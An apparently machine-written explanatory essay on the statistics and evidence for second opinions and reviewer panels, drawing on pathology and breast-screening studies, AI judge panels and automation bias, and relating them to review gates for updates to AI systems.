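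The improvement over a single reviewer is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). It peaks at about 10 percentage points, when p is about 0.79. Larger panels raise accuracy further when p is above one half and lower it further when p is below one half. Nine reviewers who are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority 95% of the time, but nine who are each right 40% of the time do so 27% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

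The organisation needs to pay for a third opinion only when the first two reviewers disagree, because the third cannot change the outcome if they agree. At p = 0.75, the first two disagree on 37.5% of cases.

The p in the formula is the chance that a reviewer is right about a particular case, and an average over many cases can mislead about how much voting helps. Reviewers who are right on 75% of proposals overall might be right every time on half of them and no better than a coin toss on the other half. A majority of three would then still be right 75% of the time, because voting doesn't help with either half.

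### Two panels, one proposal

A novel case may have no right answer, and reviewers may simply be divided on it. Suppose 60% of the qualified reviewers would approve a proposal, 40% would reject it, and none of them would change their minds. Two reviewers picked at random would disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

Panels of three barely improve on this. Each panel approves with probability 0.6² × (3 − 1.2), or 65%, so two panels disagree with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or 46%.

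| Split of opinion | Two single reviewers differ | Two panels of three differ | Two panels of nine differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 75/25 | 38% | 26% | 9% |
| 60/40 | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Small panels make decisions much more repeatable when one or two reviewers in ten hold an unusual view, but they barely help when the profession is divided. With a 60/40 split, panels would need about 100 people to reduce the chance that two panels disagree to 4%. An organisation could make its decisions consistent by appointing the same three people to every panel, but with that split, 35% of the possible three-person panels would consistently decide against the profession's majority view.

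### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The formula for a majority of three assumes that reviewers err independently. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The study examined an agent that repairs programs and rewrites its own stored instructions, where each new instruction has to pass automatic tests. The calculation applies equally to human reviewers.

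Let π be the share of proposals that are beneficial, G the average gain from a beneficial one and L the average loss from a harmful one. The gate accepts beneficial proposals with probability α and harmful ones with probability β. The updates improve the system on average only if

παG > (1 − π)βL

If the gate requires every check to pass and the checks make their mistakes independently, their rates of false acceptance multiply. Two reviewers who each approve 20% of harmful updates will then both approve 4% of them. If both are fooled by the same updates, β stays at 20%. Between these extremes, β is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes on harmful updates. A correlation of 0.4 gives a β of about 10%, so the second reviewer prevents about half of the false approvals, compared with four-fifths if the mistakes were independent.

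A low correlation between two checks' errors doesn't guarantee that the second check helps, either. Cheng and colleagues compared a weak test, based on examples the agent could see, with a stronger one based on hidden examples. Over 479 comparisons, the weak test wrongly passed 209 proposals and the strong test wrongly passed 12, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.164. Requiring both tests to pass gave the same decisions as using the strong test alone, because the weak test had also passed the 12 proposals that the strong test missed. An organisation choosing a second reviewer should therefore ask how many of the first reviewer's mistakes that person would catch.

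Shared errors are a particular problem for panels of AI judges. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have made them all wrong on fewer than one.

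*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel of ten AI judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Using different model families or differently styled prompts did not remove the judges' shared errors.

### The cost of rejecting good updates

Requiring two approvals lets through fewer harmful updates but also blocks more good ones. Suppose half of all proposals are good, each reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the harmful ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent. The last three columns show the average effect per proposal, in units of the gain from one good update.

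| Rule | Good updates approved | Harmful updates approved | Harm equals gain | Harm 3 times gain | Harm 10 times gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Two, both must approve | 81% | 4% | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A majority vote works best when a bad update does as much harm as a good one does good, and requiring two approvals works best when the harm is much greater. The choice also depends on how many of the proposed updates are good. If nine in ten were good, as may be the case after automatic checks have removed the worst, requiring two approvals would beat a single reviewer only if a bad update did more than five times as much harm as a good one did good.

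Ma and Wu (2026) show in *When Validation Stops Learning* that a gate can be too cautious. A gate that rejects every proposed update never adopts a bad one, so they propose counting missed opportunities as well. They measure the share of rounds in which the gate adopted no good enough update, counting only rounds where at least one was proposed.

Researchers tested several gates on a simple simulated robot that learned ten pushing tasks in sequence. Each gate was a statistical test used to decide whether to accept an update, based on the robot's success before and after it over at most 2,000 trial runs. One gate never accepted an update, so the robot's success rate stayed at 31%. That gate could need over 4,000 paired trials to confirm that an old skill had not got more than five percentage points worse, even when the robot's behaviour had not changed.

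A better-designed gate accepted no update that broke the rules, but it missed 60% of its opportunities, and the robot finished at 60%. Without a gate, a robot that trained on both new and stored old examples reached 100%, while one that trained only on new examples forgot its earlier skills and finished at 28%. A gate therefore helped only when the method of producing updates was bad. The robot was very simple and its tasks were easy to learn separately, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about harder systems.

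An organisation cannot identify missed opportunities from an ordinary approval log, because nobody finds out what the rejected updates would have done. It could estimate them by testing a sample of the updates it rejected.

How strict a gate should be also depends on how widely each update applies. When Cheng and colleagues confined each new instruction to the kind of task it came from, a looser gate accepted 287 updates, 11 of them harmful, and the agent's average score was 0.88. A strict gate accepted 63, none harmful, and the agent averaged 0.85. When every accepted instruction applied to all tasks, the agent averaged 0.79 with the strict gate and 0.74 with the looser one.

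### Panels built from biopsy readings

Human reviewers' errors are neither independent nor identical, so the benefit of a second opinion has to be estimated from data. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used the 6,900 readings from the breast biopsy test described earlier. For each slide, they formed every possible ordered set of three pathologists who had read it, more than five million sets in all. If the first two pathologists agreed, the simulation used their diagnosis. If they disagreed, it used the diagnosis that the third pathologist shared with one of them, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed.

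In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) did the same with the skin biopsy readings, using 11.6 million sets of three. Both studies defined an error as a difference from the reference diagnosis.

| | Breast, one reader | Breast, two or three | Skin, one reader | Skin, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 24.7% | 18.1% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
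| Diagnosis too severe | 9.9% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Diagnosis not severe enough | 14.8% | 12.1% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Two decisions on one slide agree | 70.4% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 64.3% |
| κ between decisions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

For breast biopsies, the formula for three independent reviewers predicts that errors would fall from 24.7% to 15.3%. The simulated panels achieved about 70% of that improvement. One reason for the shortfall is that the slides varied so much in difficulty. Panels had few errors to correct on invasive cancer, while the error rate for atypia started at 52% and stayed above 34% under all 12 strategies that Elmore and colleagues tried.

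The atypia slide received 13 diagnoses of atypia, nine of benign tissue and five of DCIS. If three of those 27 pathologists were chosen at random and the middle of their diagnoses were used, the result would be atypia 67% of the time, benign 25% and DCIS 8%. That is an improvement on a single reader, who would say atypia 48% of the time. But 20 of the 67 percentage points come from panels in which all three disagreed and atypia was chosen only because it lies between the other two diagnoses. Reviewers at a gate who propose three different rules usually have no middle one to choose.

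The skin panels halved the rate of over-calling, meaning diagnoses more severe than the reference, but left under-calling about the same. Voting removes mistakes that only one reader makes, and over-calls were mostly of that kind, but readers often made the same under-calls. Panels chose too mild a class for moderately abnormal moles 66% of the time, compared with 63% for single readers, though the difference is within the margin of error.

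The panels therefore became more consistent but not much more accurate. Agreement between two decisions rose by nearly 10 percentage points, while errors fell by only 3. In Sibony and Sunstein's terms, the second opinions reduced noise but left the bias. Even the gain in consistency was limited. Two panels agreed on a skin biopsy 64% of the time, slightly less often than a single pathologist had repeated an earlier diagnosis when rereading the same slide months later (67%).

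Voting did not reduce overall agreement with the reference diagnosis on the difficult skin classes, although single readers matched it on fewer than half of those slides. The 50% threshold applies to yes/no questions. With five classes, the reference diagnosis can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several classes.

### Which cases to send to a second reader

Having a second reader for every slide more than doubles the number of readings, because some slides then need a third. In the breast simulation, about 30% did, which brought the total to about 230 readings per 100 slides. The total for skin was about 245. Both teams therefore tested strategies that required fewer readings, sending a case to a second reader only if the first gave a serious diagnosis, wanted another opinion or worked under a policy that required one.

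The skin results show the differences most clearly. The workload figures marked "about", and the range, are estimates from the single readings.

| Cases that get a second opinion | Share of cases | Too severe | Not severe enough | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| First reader diagnoses thicker invasive melanoma | about 21% | 4.7% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| First reader diagnoses any invasive melanoma | about 36% | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
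| First reader diagnoses any melanoma, including non-invasive | 36–58% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| First reader wants one | 43% | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| First reader wants one or policy requires it | over 43% | 3.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| All | 100% | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |

Reviewing only the serious diagnoses did not reduce errors. It corrected some overly serious diagnoses, but it also let two later readers overrule a first reader who had correctly diagnosed melanoma, and nobody rechecked the melanomas that the first reader had called harmless. The same would happen at a gate that sends every approval to a second reviewer and lets every rejection stand. It would approve fewer bad updates and reject more good ones. That may be the right choice when bad updates are very harmful, but it does not make the gate more accurate in general.

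Asking the first reader whether they wanted a second opinion worked much better. It produced about three-quarters of the improvement from reading everything twice, with 43% as many second readings. Since nearly half of the errors in the breast test were in readings for which the pathologist had not wanted another opinion, this suggests that colleagues often repeat the errors a first reader doesn't suspect, so a second reading of those cases corrects relatively few.

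The breast results were similar. Errors fell to 19.2% when pathologists got a second opinion whenever they wanted one or their laboratory's policy required it, close to the 18.1% from reading every slide twice. Pathologists wanted a second opinion on just over a third of slides, and the policy requirements would have added some more.

Requiring a second opinion only for slides first read as invasive cancer added the least work, with 10.4% of readings needing one, but the error rate fell only to 23.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Yet most American laboratories with a second-opinion policy have adopted this rule. It may still be worthwhile because so much follows from a cancer diagnosis. But it adds work for the diagnosis pathologists already agree on most, and laboratories would not have required 71% of the second opinions their own pathologists wanted.

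A broader rule required a second reading of every breast slide first read as atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. It cut over-calling of benign tissue from 12.9% to 6.0%. About 60% of slides in the test needed a second reading, but far fewer would in practice, because most biopsies are benign.

### Better reviewers or more reviewers

For skin biopsies, choosing the right reader mattered more than adding readers. Piepkorn and colleagues compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have specialist training or certification in skin disease.

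| Readers | All errors |
|---|---|
| One general pathologist | 52.8% |
| General pathologists throughout | 50.1% |
| Two general pathologists, dermatopathologist as third | 46.0% |
| General pathologist first, dermatopathologists as second and third | 40.7% |
| One dermatopathologist | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologists throughout | 36.7% |

A single dermatopathologist did far better than a panel of generalists, and as well as a generalist whose work one or two dermatopathologists had checked. If specialists are available, an organisation could save effort by sending difficult cases straight to them.

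Part of the specialists' advantage may come from how the researchers measured errors. The three experienced pathologists who set the reference diagnoses were among the study's authors, and dermatopathologists may have been more likely to share their way of classifying moles. Specialists also mistook ordinary moles for something more serious more often than generalists did (9.7% versus 6.5%).

In the breast study, experience made less difference. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time on their own, compared with 26.4% for the rest. Panels drawn from all the pathologists had an error rate of 18.1%, lower than that of a single experienced pathologist, and panels of experienced pathologists had the lowest rate, at 14.3%.

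Adding weaker reviewers can also make the verdict less accurate than the best reviewer's alone. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is above their average of 70% but below the best reviewer's 90%. *System 2 Diagnostic Process for the Next Generation of Physicians*, a review, concludes that pooling works best among doctors of similar accuracy.

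If an organisation knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can weight their votes. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used the weight log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the reviewer's accuracy. This gives a reviewer who is right 90% of the time twice the weight of one who is right 75% of the time. In the paper's tests on mammograms, this worked only slightly better than weighting all votes equally.

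Seniority is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) formed virtual groups of three to nine British family doctors using data from two earlier experiments. In both, the group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average doctor's. The diagnosis of the doctor with the most years of experience was generally less accurate than the average doctor's, and that of the most confident doctor was little or no better.

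### Larger panels

Wolf and colleagues had 101 radiologists' decisions on 182 mammograms and knew which of the women had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without it. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and counted a woman as recalled if enough of the group had recalled her.

The quorum, the number of votes required for recall, can be set to find more cancers or to reduce false alarms. Compared with a single radiologist, groups of five could find more cancers (86%) with about as many false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms (23%) while finding about as many cancers. Five radiologists with the same average rates but fully independent errors could have improved both rates at once by simple majority, finding 91% of the cancers with 21% false alarms. The gap suggests how much of the theoretical benefit is lost because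 some mammograms mislead many radiologists.

The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists. To save time, Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two independent readers and bringing in a larger group only when the two disagree. Stopping when two readers agree never changes the result of a majority of three, but here it can leave in place a shared mistake that the larger group could have corrected.

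A quorum works better than a fixed majority for a gate, because the organisation can raise it for updates that would be dangerous if wrong and lower it for updates that are easy to undo. A quorum also avoids the 50% condition. If 45% of reviewers would approve a typical good update and 10% a typical harmful one, a majority rule would reject most good updates, but a large panel with a 30% quorum would separate good updates from harmful ones fairly well.

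General medical diagnosis is more like a novel update, because doctors have to come up with answers instead of choosing from a list. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. To combine a group's lists, the researchers gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, then added up the points. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

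Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, pairs 75% and groups of nine 85.6%. Pairs of doctors from outside the relevant specialty (77.7%) also beat specialists working alone (66.3%). The specialists had little advantage to begin with, since non-specialists working alone were right on 63.9% of the same cases, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the skin biopsy result.

Two features of the method overstate how well the groups would perform as a gate. The method gave credit for answers beyond a group's first choice, but a gate has to act on one answer. When only the first choice counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) also pointed out, in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, that Barnett and colleagues had merged different wordings of the correct diagnosis but not of wrong ones,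 so votes for a wrong diagnosis could be split between synonyms.

Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed the cases with software that matched the diagnoses to a standard medical vocabulary without access to the correct answers. Single doctors were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%, again counting any of the top three diagnoses. These figures are lower than the original ones partly because the matching was stricter, which discarded 13% of the diagnoses and left 1,333 cases. Groups still did better than single doctors, but the reanalysis used the same set of answers, so it was not a new test.

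Reviewers who suggest revisions to an AI system's rules would face the same difficulty. Someone has to decide which suggestions amount to the same rule before counting votes, and there is no standard vocabulary for that.

Choosing a group's most common diagnosis doesn't improve accuracy on every case. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues used, family doctors read written cases and were right 63% of the time on average, and voting improved accuracy on eight of the nine cases. In the other, doctors interviewed actors playing patients and were right 48% of the time. Voting reduced accuracy on five of those 12 cases when the doctors had no computer assistance. These were mostly the hardest cases, in which a wrong diagnosis was more common than the right one.

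When doctors got early suggestions from diagnostic software, voting reduced accuracy on only two of the 12. The software made individual doctors more accurate, so the right diagnosis led the vote more often. This suggests that, for novel updates, giving each reviewer better information may help as much as adding a reviewer, and may be needed before extra reviewers help at all.

### Virtual panels and real ones

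The members of a virtual panel never talk to each other, so the simulations can't show whether discussion would have made the panels better or worse. A real second reviewer might point out something the first missed, or might defer to the first reviewer's opinion. Second reviewers in these simulations also did not know the first diagnosis, whereas in practice they often do. In a survey that Elmore and colleagues cite, only about half of pathologists said they typically hid their own diagnosis when asking for a second opinion.

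In the biopsy studies, "error" also partly means disagreement with another panel, the three experts who set the reference diagnoses. Using the participants' majority diagnosis as the reference instead would not fully solve this, because a large enough panel of participants would then be right by definition. The mammogram study avoids the problem because the researchers knew who had cancer, and pooling still helped. But many proposed updates, such as a rule about when to pay suppliers early, have no such outcome to check against.

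The simulations drew panel members at random from people who mostly did not work together. An organisation's second reviewer usually belongs to the same team as the first and may have learned the job from the same people. Two such reviewers probably make more similar mistakes, so a real second opinion may correct fewer of them than a simulated one.

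## What screening and referral records show about a second reader

Breast screening records come from decisions that affected patients, unlike the results of reading tests and simulations. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers can later check which women turned out to have cancer, including those the programme had told that nothing was wrong.

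Screening programmes handle disagreement between readers differently. In the Netherlands, either reader's decision to recall a patient can be enough. In Norway, the two readers discuss the case and consult a third if they cannot agree. English centres send the case to a third reader or a group, and some do so even when both readers want a recall, to limit recalls. In the comparison with a gate, a cancer corresponds to a harmful update, and a recall corresponds to holding an update back for more checks.

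### When either reader can recall

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screening mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists read them, and the second reader of each mammogram could not see the first reader's decision.

The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Per 1,000 screens, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of false positives (recalled women who did not have cancer) from 23.4 to 28.7. The second reader's extra recalls included 6.5 false positives for every cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader's recalls.

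Without a second reader, the log would have listed those 82 women as normal. The programme would have learned of their cancers only when they developed symptoms or came back two years later, and would not have known which ones a second reader would have spotted. Their cancers made up 12% of all those the two readers found. Even with two readers, another 162 women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screen.

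The count of extra cancers may overstate the benefit. Among the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. Some of these slow-growing cancers might never have caused harm. A second reviewer at a gate might likewise catch mostly minor faults, because serious ones are easier for the first reviewer to see.

The second reading was cheap, however. A screen cost €66 in 2014, less than a tenth of which went to the radiologists. If each reader accounted for half of that share, the second cost at most €3.30 per screen, or about €4,000 per extra cancer detected. That excludes the cost of following up 530 false positives.

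All these comparisons assume that the first reader would have read the same way alone. Coolen and colleagues cannot be sure of that, because the first readers knew that a colleague could catch what they missed. If they had been reading alone, they might have recalled more women.

### How arbitration changes the result

The Dutch rule made extra false positives inevitable, because a second reader could add recalls but never cancel one. English centres use arbitration, and their records show a different pattern. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the screens of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. Their counts for the 382,490 women with a blinded second reader can be set beside the Dutch ones:

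| Per 1,000 screens | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, either can recall: cancers found | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Netherlands: false positives | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| England, splits go to arbitration: cancers found | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| England: false positives | 42.9 | 30.8 |

The two programmes screen at different intervals, and English readers recall more readily, so the figures are best compared across each row. Both programmes found about 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 screens with a second reader. But false positives rose by 23% in the Netherlands and fell by 28% in England, where arbitrators could overrule a reader who wanted a recall. Arbitration took extra work, since the blinded readers disagreed about 36 women in every 1,000.

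The English figure may slightly overstate how many more cancers are found with a second reader. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman with cancer but the arbitrators decided against it, her cancer wasn't found at that screen, so it isn't counted in the first reader's total. Norwegian records give an idea of how often this happens.

### Warnings that a meeting dismissed

BreastScreen Norway keeps each radiologist's original score as well as the final decision. Both radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus discussion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 487,118 women, each followed for two years.

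Norwegian screening found 3,024 cancers, and 697 of them (23.0%) were discordant cases, in which one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. A lone reader would be expected to catch half of these and miss the other half, or about 11.5% of all the cancers, which is almost the same as the 12% in the Dutch data. Both programmes suggest that a single reader misses about one in nine of the cancers that two readers find. The Norwegian figure could be somewhat low, because a score of 2 means "probably benign", and a radiologist who gave it might not have recalled the woman without a discussion.

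If reviewers of AI updates were as skilled as the readers in these records, and their cases as familiar, a single reviewer would miss about one in nine of the harmful updates that two would catch. The share is probably larger for novel updates, because reviewers are likely to disagree about them more often, and a single reviewer is more likely to get such cases wrong.

The two radiologists' scores also help to explain the 911 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after the screen but before the next one was due. In 735 of these women (80.7%), both radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal, so the second opinion had made no difference. Another 59 women had been recalled and cleared. The remaining 117 (12.8%) had gone to a consensus discussion and were not recalled. In 97 of those 117 cases, only one radiologist had raised a concern, and the woman might have been recalled if that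 radiologist had been working alone.

That makes the discussions look worse than they were. In them, radiologists decided not to recall 30,242 women, of whom about one in 260 had an interval cancer. The next screen found cancer in another 277. Recalling all 30,242 women would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3% and found at most 394 more cancers, or one for every 77 extra recalls. Among the women the programme did recall, one in 6.5 had cancer. Some of the 394 cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first screen. The analysis matched results by woman, not by location in the breast, so the radiologist may have been concerned about a different spot from where the cancer was found.

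Even so, the dismissed warnings had some predictive value. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a woman's first screen, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women whose warnings were dismissed as for those whom both radiologists had scored as normal. With a single reviewer, there is no second opinion to overrule, so there is no list of overruled warnings to check when something fails.

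The follow-up in the Norwegian records shows which dissenting radiologists were right to be concerned. The records don't show what those radiologists saw or why it was dismissed after discussion, and they can't identify cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Equivalent records would be hard to collect at a gate that accepts or rejects updates, because a rejected update never runs and researchers can't follow it the way they can follow a woman whom the programme dismisses.

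### When the second reader can see the first decision

Screening software in the UK lets the second reader look up the first reader's decision and name. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this affected decisions, using 83,265 screens from north-east Scotland that 11 readers had judged in 81 pairings.

In the Scottish records, agreement between the two readers (κ) was higher when the more experienced one went first. The order should not matter if they read independently. The correlation between κ and the second reader's lead in years of experience was −0.40. It seems that junior readers tended to go along with senior colleagues, while senior readers felt freer to disagree with junior ones.

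The records do not show whether a second reader had looked at the first decision, so the explanation is an inference. The researchers found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it found. But there were only 712 cancers, about nine per pair, and no data on interval cancers, so the researchers could easily have missed a harmful effect.

The English data are more direct, because they record whether the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. When the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. Unblinded second readers saw 39,407 such recalls. If the whole gap came from second readers deferring to the first, about 2,200 women missed an arbitration they would otherwise have had. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing the decision made no difference.

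Screening in which the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision had fewer false positives and found about as many cancers. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer if the second reader was blinded and 20.6% if not. Cooper and colleagues caution that blinding may not fully explain the difference. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, yet they also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.1% versus 5.4%).

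Blinding has a different effect when either reader can recall a patient. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinded second readers and 76% with unblinded ones, but blinding also led to more false positives. Unblinded Dutch readers apparently also deferred to colleagues who saw nothing wrong, which the English readers did not.

If an organisation's second reviewers see the first decision, its log will overstate how often the two reviewers would agree independently. The harm depends on which decisions the second reviewers copy. In England, second readers copied recalls, which led mainly to unnecessary tests. Second reviewers who copied approvals would let harmful updates through, and the log would show two approvals for each of those updates.

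### Reviewers who see the AI's suggestion first

Two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions are still not independent if both start from the same AI proposal, as they do at most gates. For example, the owners of Diviner's skills read a drafted change and the evidence for it before deciding. Experiments with radiologists give some idea of how strongly a suggestion can affect the person checking it.

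In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggested grades, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and its figures may not carry over to a working product.

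In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English screening programme judge 60 mammogram cases without AI, then judge the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it. Another 14 cases were normal mammograms on which the AI had marked something suspicious. Readers did better on these with AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

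The second result is surprising, because a misleading mark should make a false positive more likely. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false marks, and that developers should therefore concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have made them miss more cancers and clear more normal mammograms. The round with AI always came second, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Eye-tracking gives some support to the first, since readers looked at fewer points per second on the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

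False AI marks can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both conditions. However, each group gave only 30 ratings of these scans per condition, and the experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were quite susceptible to AI errors, so experience offers partial protection at best.

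AI support can still improve reviewers' average performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. But a gate is there to catch wrong proposals, and good average performance can hide poor performance on those.

One possible safeguard is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested this order with people reading X-rays. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. These losses are much smaller than in the Dratsch experiment, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison.

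A randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether clinicians did better on written diagnostic problems when they answered before seeing an AI's opinion, and found no advantage in answering first. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion at the start scored 85%, and those who saw it after working alone scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it at the start scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI scored 87% by itself, so following it was usually a good idea, and the trial provides little evidence of how well either order would protect against a bad proposal. Recording an answer first also lets an organisation measure how often proposals change reviewers' minds.

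Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) showed four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with marks made by a first reader that was either a colleague or an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the radiologists' odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Many of the AI's mistakes were marks on harmless calcium deposits, which may have been easy to recognise. But the radiologists also rejected 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and none that a colleague had marked.

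The radiologists corrected 19.1% of errors when they were told whether the first reader was a person or an AI, up from 13.6% when they were not told. Their own errors still tended to match the first reader's. They missed 4% of the cancers that the first reader had marked and 62% of those that the first reader had missed. Some of that difference must arise because cancers that one reader misses are usually harder to see. Even so, a second reviewer who starts from the first one's notes provides weak protection against omissions.

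### Trials that replace the second reader with AI

A shortage of radiologists has led several programmes to test AI in place of the second reader. These trials also help show what the human second reader contributed.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen in which researchers hid the AI's result until two people had read the mammogram and any arbitration was over. Routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the programme had cleared. Reviewers checked these cases again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. Arbitrators had already considered four of those 11 women and cleared them. An independent reading was therefore still useful after two readers and an arbitration, though it took about 120 extra reviews, most lasting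 no more than 30 seconds, to find each additional cancer.

The researchers also simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. This would have removed 37% of the human reading without missing any of the 106 cancers, because the human second reader had found no cancers in the mammograms that the first reader and the AI both cleared. With so few cancers, though, the simulation could not rule out a small loss in detection.

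A better second reader doesn't help much if arbitrators dismiss what it finds. In a study by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated thousands of past cases from two London centres. In one arm they saw the opinions of the two original readers, and in the other those of the first reader and a Google AI system. The table shows the share of women whom at least one reader wanted to recall and the share recalled after arbitration.

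| Women, by when they were diagnosed | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer found before the next screen | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

With the AI as second reader, the first stage flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that doctors had found only later. Arbitrators then dismissed about three-quarters of these. Even when both readers were human, arbitrators dismissed 7% of the cancers that the original programme had recalled and confirmed.

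*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), an article for Google, describes 93 of the dismissals as arbitrators mistakenly overruling a correct AI recall. That is too harsh on the arbitrators. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84, and it had marked only the cancer in just 24. An arbitrator who dismissed a harmless spot had judged the evidence correctly, even though the woman had cancer.

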